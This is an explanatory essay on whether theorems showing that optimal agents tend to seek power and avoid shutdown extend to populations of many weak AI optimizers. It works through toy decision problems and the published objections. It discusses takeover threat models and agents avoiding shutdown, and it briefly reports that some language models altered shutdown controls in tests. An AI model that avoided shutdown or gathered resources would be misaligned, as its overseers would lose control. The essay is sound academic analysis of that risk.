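# Do power-seeking theorems about single optimal agents hold for populations of weak optimizers?

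## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what decision-makers tend to do. They grew out of instrumental convergence, an older, informal claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) proved a form of this claim for a single agent that always chooses optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that the agent choose optimally. Both papers deal with one decision-maker at a time, and it is an open question how much of the result holds when many imperfect agents share an environment.

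Suppose a company gives a whole data centre to one highly capable AI system and tells it to design a better battery. The system has an obvious reason to gather more chips, money and attention from the engineers who decide what gets built, which would all help with the task. Now suppose the same data centre instead runs a million weaker systems with different tasks, such as booking freight, writing advertisements and sorting insurance claims. Each is only slightly more likely to do what serves its task than to do something else, and they all draw on the same chips, budgets and human attention. It is much less obvious whether these systems will collectively gather those resources, or whether any one of them will ever hold much.

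A million agents is a modest population. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range for the most capable models as 33 to 171 million agents running at once. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, limits these numbers by restricting how many chips manufacturers can make.

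Turner's dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sketches two futures. In one, thousands of narrow systems that nobody can remove compete for people's resources and attention. In the other, very intelligent agents collude and take the resources they need. Turner thinks humanity has effectively lost control in both, but a theorem about a single strong decision-maker is much more directly relevant to the colluding agents than to the narrow systems.

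### Agents, goals and means

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent roughly as a system that has goals in and beliefs about the external world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A program that only answers questions fits this description poorly compared with one that places orders and runs software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on their environment.

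Formal work simplifies the agent's situation. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, for instance how many servers the agent holds and which jobs are waiting. The agent takes an action, which leads to a new state, possibly with some chance involved. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. A *reward function* assigns each state a number representing how well it serves the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, the standard model of this kind, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

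The reward function in these models describes the agent's goal. It may differ from the score that developers used in training. Turner and Tadepalli warn that rewarding a network during training changes the network but does not ensure that it will pursue reward.

The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. The agent multiplies a reward by it once for every step it has to wait. Suppose a hypothetical agent has one server. It can finish a small job immediately for a reward of 1, or spend two steps acquiring a second server and then finish a large job for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the large job is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 now, so the agent does better to get the server. With a factor of 0.5, the large job is worth only 0.75, so the agent does better to finish the small job. An *optimal policy* is one whose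 total discounted reward is at least as high as any other policy's.

The agent wants the second server only as an *instrumental goal*, something worth having for the sake of something else. A *final goal* is something the agent values for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the claim that although final goals differ enormously, some instrumental goals, such as a server, a bank balance or continued existence, help with a great many of them. Turner and colleagues group such means under the term *power*, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

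### Four ways to be a weak optimizer

A weak optimizer is an agent that only slightly favours the actions that serve its goal. Agents can be weak in several ways, and the differences matter to whether the power-seeking theorems hold.

Noisy choice is the easiest kind of weakness to put into a formula. The agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, but not reliably. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β is a *rationality parameter*. When β is zero, every action is equally likely; as β grows without limit, the probability that the agent takes the best action approaches 1. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base a measure of goal-directedness on this formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. In their example, a mouse has a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Its score is how much better an observer predicts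 its moves by assuming that it is after the cheese than by assuming that it moves at random. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that always goes the right way scores 0.69, and one that goes the right way 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. By the same calculation, a mouse that goes the right way 51 percent of the time scores about 0.0002, so an afternoon of watching it would give little evidence that it is after the cheese. In the server example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a rationality parameter of 0.1 gives the agent a 54 percent chance of going for the second server.

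An agent that plans only a short way ahead may still choose optimally for its own objective. Turner and colleagues note that when the discount factor is zero, an optimal policy just moves to whichever next state has the highest reward. Other agents may value the distant future but be unable to compute more than a few steps ahead. Both kinds of agent disregard acquisitions that pay off late. For example, the agent with one server never acquires another at a discount factor of 0.5.

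A *satisficer* accepts any option above a threshold and, in the simplest version, picks among the acceptable ones at random. In the server example, with the discount factor back at 0.9, both options pass a threshold of 0.8, so the agent chooses each half the time. With a threshold of 2, it goes for the server every time, as a perfect maximizer would. A satisficer is therefore a weak optimizer only if its threshold is low.

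Finally, an agent may have a goal that barely affects its behaviour. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that large language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act as optimizers. Much of what such a system does may come from patterns in its training text. Suppose an agent does the job in hand out of habit 95 percent of the time, and consults its goal and acquires the second server the other 5 percent. An observer can predict the habit very well, so it is not noise. The paper splits the errors of AI systems into a consistent part, which it associates with pursuit of a wrong goal, and an inconsistent part. A rigid habit that led to mistakes would count towards the consistent part even though no goal caused it.

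An agent with no goal that tossed a coin between the two options would get the server half the time. Compared with that baseline, the noisy chooser gets the server more often, the undemanding satisficer equally often, and the short planner and the creature of habit less often. So from the phrase "a million weak optimizers" alone, we can't tell even whether the population would favor the extra resource.

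Weak pursuit also differs from weak ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The measure is how far the agent's performance exceeds random play, divided by how far it would exceed random play if the agent made full use of its abilities. If random play earns 10 points, full effort 20 and the agent 12, the ratio is 0.2. An agent with little ability scores 1 if it makes full use of what it has. Ability still matters to the argument about power, because it limits which options the agent can reach. Turner and Tadepalli observe that a learning algorithm that explores too poorly to leave the first room of a video game cannot respond to rewards outside that room.

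### Three inferences

Extending the power-seeking theorems from a single optimal agent to a population of weak optimizers takes three inferences, and any one of them could fail even if the others held.

One question is whether results about optimal agents also hold for weak ones. Turner and colleagues confine their results to optimal policies, though they expect the main conclusions to generalize, partly because the field keeps working to bring learned policies closer to the optimum. But a tendency can persist in a weaker agent and still become very small. With a rationality parameter of 3, the noisy agent goes for the second server 99 percent of the time. At 0.1 the figure is 54 percent, and at 0.01 it is 50.4 percent. The agent favours the server in all three cases, but in the last, knowing this is almost useless for predicting what the agent will do.

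A different inference goes from "most possible goals" to "most agents in an actual population". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence conflates two claims. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents is likely to pursue those means. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because Thorstad also values the welfare of others and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once, and a means that serves one may conflict with another.

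The word "most" in the theorems also needs care, because it counts the ways of swapping values among outcomes, not how likely each way is. Thorstad imagines being able to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Four different values can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways, and a crime gets the highest value in 18 of them. That doesn't make a passer-by three times as likely to be a criminal as not, and adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making the passer-by more dangerous.

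Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" in their theorems is a plain count of permuted goals, some of which may be likelier than others in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify good goals, but may find it hard to specify ones that do not reward harmful power-seeking. Tarsney treats the equal weighting of goals as a way of expressing ignorance about what an agent wants. That seems right, and it makes the count a reasonable starting point for an agent we know nothing about. We do know something about deployed AI agents, including who trained them, on what data and for which customers. Having many agents does not make up for missing evidence about their goals either. If a million agents run on four underlying models, they amount to only four draws from the process that produced their goals, apart from whatever variety their users' instructions add.

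The remaining inference goes from what individuals do to what the population ends up holding. Recent work on AI safety stresses that a similar inference can fail for good behaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that agents that each behave as intended need not do so together. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of agents that would not spread misinformation alone but together produce a cascade that amplifies a false belief. The inference can also fail for power-seeking, because agents that each grasp for resources may leave one another with very little.

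This can happen because agents can block each other. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that whoever speaks up gets the toppings they ask for. Each of them has complete power over the order. Once they want different things and stop deferring, one person can have power over the outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Adding up what each agent could achieve if the others didn't interfere therefore gives a total that no group could achieve.

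When there are several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so game theorists work with the *Nash equilibrium* instead. This is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Suppose two agents share a pool of servers, and each can draw on it lightly or heavily. If both draw lightly, each gets 3, and if both draw heavily, each gets 1. If only one draws heavily, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Drawing heavily is better for each agent whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to draw heavily and get 1. Two agents that chose by tossing coins would average 2 each, twice what perfect optimizers get in this game.

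Agents may also be copies of one another. If a million agents each independently have a 54 percent chance of trying to acquire a second server, close to 540,000 of them will try. If they are copies that receive the same input and share the same random numbers, either all of them will try or none will.

The supply of servers is also limited. Suppose there are 100,000 spare servers. A million perfect optimizers would all try to take one, and in the noisy population about 540,000 agents would. In both cases the servers run out, and 100,000 agents each hold one more than before. No agent has gained much, but the people who might have used those servers lose them just as surely as if a single agent had taken them all. In the population that acts from habit, only 50,000 agents would try to take one, leaving half the servers available. If a million agents decided by coin toss, about 500,000 would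 try to take one and the servers would run out again, so a shortage is not by itself evidence that any agent was seeking power.

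## The theorem about optimal agents, and what it does not show

Turner and colleagues explain their theorem with an environment of eight states. The agent starts at a junction, where it can move into a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and, beyond it, an upper and a lower corner. Once inside a room, the agent can't return to the junction. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either corner indefinitely or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower corner, but if it enters the upper one, it must go back down on the next move.

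Intuitively, the right-hand room leaves the agent the most freedom, and shutdown leaves it the least. The theorem makes this intuition precise and connects it to what an optimal agent would do.

### Measuring power

For a state s and a discount factor γ, the formal measure is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for the present state s. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it followed the best policy for R. E is an average over many reward functions, weighted by how likely we think each one is. The average is needed because power is supposed to be useful for many goals, and without it the formula would measure how well the agent can do at only one.

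Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, so R(s) reflects no control over the future. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into an average reward per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. From a corner of the right-hand room it can settle in whichever corner is better. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER of the corner is 2/3. From the lower left corner the agent can also choose the better of two corners for its next step, but on the step after that it will be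 in the lower corner either way. Its rewards therefore average 2/3 and 1/2 in turn, and its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

These figures depend on which goals we think likely. If we were certain that the agent valued only shutdown, shutdown would have the highest POWER of any state. To say that the right-hand room has more POWER in general, Turner and colleagues need a comparison that doesn't depend on one set of guesses about the goal.

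### Copies, orbits and "most"

They begin by describing options without reference to any goal. A *visit distribution* lists how often the agent will be in each state if it follows a given policy, with later visits counting for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays in the lower right corner forever makes 10 discounted visits there. One that starts in the lower left corner and keeps alternating makes about 5.3 visits to that corner and 4.7 to the upper one. A policy's value is the sum of each state's visits times its reward, so the visit distributions available from a state capture everything about the agent's options that could affect that value. Shutdown has one visit distribution. The lower left corner has two, since the agent can stay or alternate, and the lower right corner has three, since the agent can also move up and stay there.

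Swapping the labels of the two lower corners, and of the two upper corners, turns the options on the left into "stay in the lower right corner" and "alternate between the right-hand corners". The agent on the right already has both of these. It can also settle in the upper corner, an option with no counterpart on the left. In the paper's terms, the options on the right *contain a copy* of the options on the left.

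The same idea of swapping defines "most goals". The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its rewards among the states. With eight different rewards, the orbit contains 40,320 reward functions. Going right is optimal "for most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour right over left as favour left over right. Turner and colleagues compare the arrangements to voters, with those that favour neither direction abstaining.

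The proof pairs each arrangement of rewards that makes going left strictly better with one that makes going right strictly better. It does this by exchanging the rewards of the two rooms, state for state. After the exchange, the agent can earn on the right everything it could have earned on the left. The left now offers at most what the right offered before, because the left-hand room allows fewer routes, so going right is better. Two different left-favouring arrangements never turn into the same right-favouring one, so the right-favouring arrangements are at least as numerous. A similar exchange shows that going right leads to more POWER for most goals. Both results hold at every discount factor.

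This argument doesn't establish how large the majority is. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, there are eight possible arrangements. Left and right tie, with each the best move in three. Shutdown is best in one, and in the last the reward is at the junction, where it doesn't affect the choice. If two states are rewarded and the discount factor is 0.9, there are 28 arrangements. Right is the best move in ten, left in eight and shutdown in seven, and left and right are equally good in the other three. So "most" in this theorem can mean a tie or ten against eight, although Turner and colleagues prove that right comes out strictly ahead in at least some orbits.

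### What they proved about shutdown, and what they conjectured about resources

The result about shutdown needs a more patient agent than the result about the two rooms, one that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. For such an agent, only where it ends up matters. Shutdown is one place to end up, and there are usually many others, so for most goals the agent ends up somewhere else. In an illustrative calculation for the small environment with random rewards, an average-reward agent has a 47 percent chance of going right, 29 percent of going left and 24 percent of choosing shutdown. The share for shutdown shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A player that walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player that avoids it can still reach thousands of different patterns of continued play.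 Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

Thorstad gives a simplified version of the theorem in which going left beats shutdown for most goals at every discount factor. That is more than Turner and colleagues prove, and it is false in their own environment. Suppose every state is worth 1 except one, which is worth 0. At any discount factor below 1, shutdown beats going left if the worthless state is the left-hand entrance or the lower left corner, and going left beats shutdown only if the worthless state is shutdown itself. Shutdown therefore wins for two of these goals and going left for one. If the agent cares only about its long-run average, a worthless entrance makes no difference, so each option wins for one goal. Thorstad's objections don't depend on this error, but the error matters for weak optimizers because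 the shutdown result doesn't cover agents that discount the future heavily.

Optimal agents also do not always seek POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, the action leading to less POWER is optimal two times out of three, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour.

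The small environment contains no resources and no second agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around, and this conjecture connects the theorem to AI risk. They write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER disempower others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

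### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that even a sound result about shutdown would support the wrong step in the case for catastrophe. People who fear an AI takeover first need to show that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Resistance to shutdown matters later, as a reply to the proposal to switch such agents off. An agent whose goal is to save the whales also has a reason to keep running, but that alone doesn't make it a threat.

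A defender can reply that people control the off switch, so an agent that wants to keep running has some reason to weaken their control. That seems right, but the theorem doesn't show how much the agent would give up to do so. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that AIs might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but need not destroy every competitor, since they may care at least modestly about people in other states.

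Gallow (*Instrumental divergence*, 2024) questions whether an agent that kept its options open would be bad for humans at all. Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In Turner and colleagues' model, a goal assigns values to states, but Sia's desires can concern any feature of how the world goes, including Sia's own choices. For example, an agent that loves computing the digits of pi might prefer to keep computing rather than stop to turn humanity into hardware. On these assumptions, in a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are.

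Sia again prefers to keep its options open when it makes a series of choices. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes, the first is Sia's favourite one time in five, so Sia waits 80 percent of the time. This is close to Turner and colleagues' result, though Gallow starts from quite different assumptions.

But a future with more choices need not have fewer humans in it. Other people often force decisions on us, and Gallow points out that a future without them might contain fewer choices for Sia to make. A bias towards more choices can also favour options that put Sia's survival at risk. Suppose Sia can either stop safely, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying, and then face the same decision again if it lives. Playing opens up more possible choices, so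 random desires tend to favour it.

An agent with random desires is also biased towards plans that leave less to chance, which counts against bids for power because they are often unpredictable. In reply to comments on a draft, Gallow wrote that plans for gaining power are more likely to be chosen because there are more of them, but less likely because they are less predictable, and that it was hard to know which effect would be larger.

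The best answer to Gallow is probably that companies want agents that increase revenue, output or some other quantity that adds up over time, not agents with random desires about every detail of history. Staying in operation and having more resources usually helps with such goals, which is a good reason to expect some power-seeking from these agents. But this argument relies on knowing what sort of goals people build into AI systems, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

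### Which goals should count

The same difficulty is behind an objection from Thorstad, who replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either room, and by the theorem's logic going there is optimal for most goals.

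Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender with two unattractive choices. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case we could make them safe by building a Dreamland. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them about equally. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states, or infer that it would avoid shutdown merely because shutdown is a single state.

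A defender's best reply is to accept the second choice and count only differences that could matter to the agent's goal. An agent that wants to make batteries values the thousandth sheep exactly as much as the first, and both as much as shutdown. But many outcomes in the outside world differ in how many batteries exist. On this way of counting, staying out of Dreamland and avoiding shutdown are useful for the same reason. The reply saves the conclusion for agents with goals about the outside world, but the defender can no longer claim that it holds for most goals of any kind.

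Thorstad's point that rearranged values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them applies to shutdown as well as to the old lady crossing the street. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each corner of the left-hand room at 2 and each corner of the right-hand room at 1. It will choose shutdown. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the right-hand corners, the agent will go right, but Thorstad sees no reason to believe that reasonably good training could easily have produced that agent.

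One way to meet this objection is to consider only goals that training could have produced, as Krakovna and Kramár did in 2023. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports their formal argument that an agent which learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This restriction removes many of the arrangements that Thorstad finds implausible, but the problem of weighting remains. Training may favour some compatible goals heavily over others, so counting them could still mislead.

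### Tarsney's version, and an agent that is one of millions

Tarsney rebuilds the argument without assuming that the agent adds up rewards over time. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and each strategy gives it a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. Tarsney assumes that the agent has some preference among outcomes, that every set of preferences is possible, and that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values rearranged among them. An option gives the agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available.

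How well power predicts the agent's choice depends on what "wider" means. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing capacity might, the agent will choose it with probability 1. The prediction is weaker if the option contains a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries rather than the lotteries themselves. Suppose an agent can accept a lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, or it can choose from a pair of lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The pair contains a relabelled copy of the single lottery, plus an extra one. The agent will take the single lottery if it prefers A to B and choose from the pair if it prefers B to A. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra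 lottery doesn't make the agent any more likely to choose the pair.

Many options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can take one of two actions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid only one outcome should take the first action, which guarantees success, while the second would succeed 11 times in 12. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options, by power or by anything else, could predict agents' choices when we know so little about their goals.

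The ranking problem disappears for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of the kind Tarsney considers could do better in any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence best predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of reaching absolute or near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest has no real chance of getting close to absolute power and seeking more power is risky.

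One agent among a million is normally in the second situation, and this can change whether a rational agent should bid for power, even if its goal stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 10 percent chance of getting what it wants, and that a failed bid would reduce that to zero. If a successful bid would raise the chance to 99 percent, the bid is worth making even when it is almost 90 percent likely to fail. If success would raise the chance only to 10.1 percent, the agent should refuse any bid with more than about a 1 percent risk of failure.

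Tarsney's result about options that extend the range in every direction applies however small the gain is, so an optimal agent would take even an idle server or an unused permission if it gave up nothing by doing so. This behavior is enough to empty the shared pool of spare servers described earlier, even if none of the million agents would take a serious risk to gain power.

Absolute power also depends on which outcomes the agent cares about. If a freight-booking agent cares only whether its shipments arrive, a carrier account and a generous spending limit might give it near-absolute power over all it cares about. We should expect it to want those things, but to gain little from more power. An agent with ambitions for the whole world would still have much to gain, even if it ran on the same model and had the same resources.

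Agents in a large population may also be unable to use some of the options that count toward their POWER. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy chooses the winning lottery ticket, but this hardly gives you the power to win the lottery. They therefore suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows, rather than the best possible one. In their example, one path leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach. Another leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomical number. The second path has more POWER for most goals, but an agent that hasn't discovered the two rare actions has more usable power on the first.

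We can apply the original theorem to one member of a population only if we treat the other members as part of its environment and assume that they don't change their behaviour in response to it. Even then, the agent's options must match exactly after relabelling, including the probabilities. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes this condition hard to satisfy, and a million other agents, each acting somewhat unpredictably, would add a lot of it. Where the match fails, we can't use the theorem to tell whether the agent will tend to keep its options open.

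## From optimal to weakly goal-directed agents

The theorem about optimal agents requires that one option leave more outcomes within reach than another, and that the agent's choice change when the values of those outcomes are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli observe that agents that choose noisily or settle for a good enough outcome also tend to change their choices in this way. They call this property *retargetability* and prove that it is sufficient for a version of the original result.

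### Death, a cherry or an apple

Their example is a Pac-Man player at a fork. If it goes left, a ghost kills it at once. If it goes right, it survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose its goal gives one of the three outcomes a utility of 1, another 0.5 and the last 0. The six ways to assign these numbers form the goal's orbit. The table lists them, along with a perfect maximizer's choice for each and how often two noisy agents, discussed below, would survive.

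| Death | Cherry | Apple | A maximizer chooses | Survival at rationality 0.1 | Survival at rationality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | death | 65.0% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | death | 65.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | cherry | 66.7% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | cherry | 68.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | apple | 68.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | apple | 66.7% | 99.3% |

The maximizer dies in two rows and survives in four. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry in the two rows where it dies, we get the two rows where it chooses the cherry. If we swap death and the apple instead, we get the two where it chooses the apple.

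A decision procedure is *simply retargetable* from death to survival if a single rearrangement turns every goal that makes death more likely into one that makes survival more likely. It is *multiply retargetable* if n different rearrangements each do this, produce only goals under consideration, and never produce the same goal twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a procedure is multiply retargetable, at least n times as many goals in each orbit make survival more likely as make death more likely.

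The proof is a short counting argument. Suppose k goals in an orbit favour death. Each of the n rearrangements turns them into k different goals that favour survival, and none of the results overlap, so at least n × k goals favour survival. In the Pac-Man example, k and n are both 2, which gives the four surviving rows. This theorem gives a minimum size for the majority, which the theorem about optimal agents didn't. With 500 kinds of fruit on the right, at least 500 times as many goals would favour going right.

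### Who counts as retargetable

This condition doesn't require the agent to be optimal, or even to have a utility function. One of Turner and Tadepalli's players has a single setting, a whole number from 1 to 6, and dies if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves it, so the settings that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by five to one.

A player that picks one of the three outcomes at random also satisfies the condition, because it is never more likely to die than to survive and so never needs retargeting. A "stubborn" player that always heads for the ghost fails, because it would die whatever its goal. A stubborn player that always survives would pass, although it can't be retargeted in the ordinary sense. The condition excludes agents that stick to the smaller set of outcomes whatever their goal, but it doesn't require an agent's behavior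 to depend on its goal.

Among agents that do have utilities, the result covers satisficers, noisy choosers, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and quantilizers, which choose at random from some top fraction of their options. More generally, it holds for any decision procedure that depends only on each option's expected utility, provided that the larger set contains enough relabelled copies of the smaller one. This includes an agent that always picks the worst outcome. In the table, such an agent dies only in the two rows where death is worth 0, so it survives for as many goals as the maximizer.

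### A slight preference between nearby outcomes

The noisy agents in the table choose each outcome with a probability proportional to exp(rationality × utility). At a rationality of 0.1, utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 give weights of about 1.105, 1.051 and 1. Even when death is the agent's favourite outcome, the agent chooses it only 35 percent of the time, because the two survival outcomes have a larger combined weight. Survival is more likely than death in all six rows. At a rationality of 10, the weights are about 22,026, 148 and 1, so the agent nearly always chooses its favourite, and survival is more likely in only four rows. The number of rows drops from six to four at a rationality of about 0.96.

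Averaged over the six rows, weak optimizers are no more likely to survive than strong ones. The chance of survival is exactly two thirds at every level of rationality. Each outcome has each utility equally often, and the agent's choice depends only on the utilities, so each outcome must come up a third of the time on average. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 0.3 also survives two thirds of the time on average, because it is certain to survive in two rows and has an even chance in the other four.

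In a one-step choice like this, the average depends on the number of outcomes on each side, not on how strongly the agent optimizes. Learning that an agent is a strong optimizer therefore doesn't change our estimate of how likely it is to survive unless we also know its goal. With a known goal, we can predict a strong optimizer's choice almost perfectly, while a very weak optimizer will survive about two thirds of the time whatever its goal.

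The two-thirds average chance of survival also depends on what we count as an outcome. If the player could choose which of four ghosts to meet, and could prefer one to another, there would be four ways to die and two to survive. The average chance of survival would then fall to one third for both the maximizer and the random player.

Habits cause more trouble for the theorem than noise does. Suppose a player runs into the ghost out of habit 40 percent of the time and maximizes its utility the rest of the time. It has a 60 percent chance of survival in four rows and no chance in two. Survival is still the likelier outcome for most goals, so the theorem holds, even though the player's average chance of survival is only 40 percent. If the player acts out of habit 60 percent of the time, death becomes the likelier outcome in every row, and the player is no longer retargetable. This matters for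 language models because much of their behaviour may come from patterns in their training text. Whether such a model keeps its options open depends partly on which actions it takes out of habit.

### Options that are many moves away

So far the agents have chosen directly among final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote that driving to a randomly chosen destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. Their random player picks an outcome at random and then competently brings it about, whereas a player that pressed random buttons would soon run into a ghost.

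Suppose an agent must make ten correct two-way choices to reach the larger set of outcomes, and a single mistake ends the attempt. A random agent succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that chooses correctly 51 percent of the time succeeds about once in 840. With 90 percent accuracy per choice, the chance of success is about 35 percent, and with 99 percent accuracy it is about 90 percent. The strength of optimization matters a great deal here, although it made no difference to the average in the one-step case.

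An agent that takes its own future mistakes into account does even worse. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent is just rational enough to get the last of the ten choices right 90 percent of the time. At the first choice, it knows that it will probably make a mistake later, so it values the right move little more than the wrong one. It gets the first choice right only 54 percent of the time and succeeds overall less than 4 percent of the time.

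The difference is smaller when an agent can start again after each mistake. A random agent then needs 2,046 moves on average to make ten correct ones in a row, while one that is right 51 percent of the time needs about 1,700 and one that is right 90 percent of the time needs about 19. A weak optimizer can therefore reach distant options if its mistakes have minor consequences and it has plenty of time. It has much less room for error when people would notice and punish its attempts to gain power.

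Turner and Tadepalli discuss distant options using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. Suppose the other four lead to death. If an agent cares only about how rewarding its first action is, at least four times as many reward settings favour a fatal action as favour the ladder. An agent that cares about what happens later will climb down under most settings, because survival leaves more outcomes open. Counting reward settings can therefore predict opposite behaviour from short-sighted and far-sighted agents in the same position.

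The player can also stay in the first room or leave it. After 1,000 steps, far more different screens are possible outside the room than inside, so an agent that could reach any of them would leave the room under most goals. Real learning algorithms are more limited. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the room, so changing its goal would not make it leave. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms might stay for a key if keys were worth more than swords, but it would leave to find a sword if those values were swapped. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores much more thoroughly, to be even more retargetable.

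They call this analysis semi-formal, but they conclude from it that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power. In 2022 they thought that training an agent was not yet dangerous, because agents couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay active against their designers' wishes. That reason is less reassuring now, because some language models found and altered shutdown controls in the tests described below.

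### What training does to the count

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only goals that training could have produced. It treats a goal as compatible with training if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end were both compatible with training. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

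Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there occurred in training, so rearranging their rewards leaves the goal compatible with training. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If shutting down is optimal, its reward must be larger, after discounting, than that of any state the agent could revisit. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of one such state lets the agent collect the larger reward repeatedly by staying active, so shutting down is no longer optimal. With n such states, shutting down is optimal for at most one goal in n + 1, or 1 percent of goals when n = 99.

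The discount factor determines how many states count. For example, a state where the agent can remain indefinitely counts if the agent can reach it within 22 moves at a discount factor of 0.9, but only if it can reach it in one move at 0.5. An agent that cares little about the future therefore has fewer reasons to avoid shutdown, even if it is optimal for the goal it has learned.

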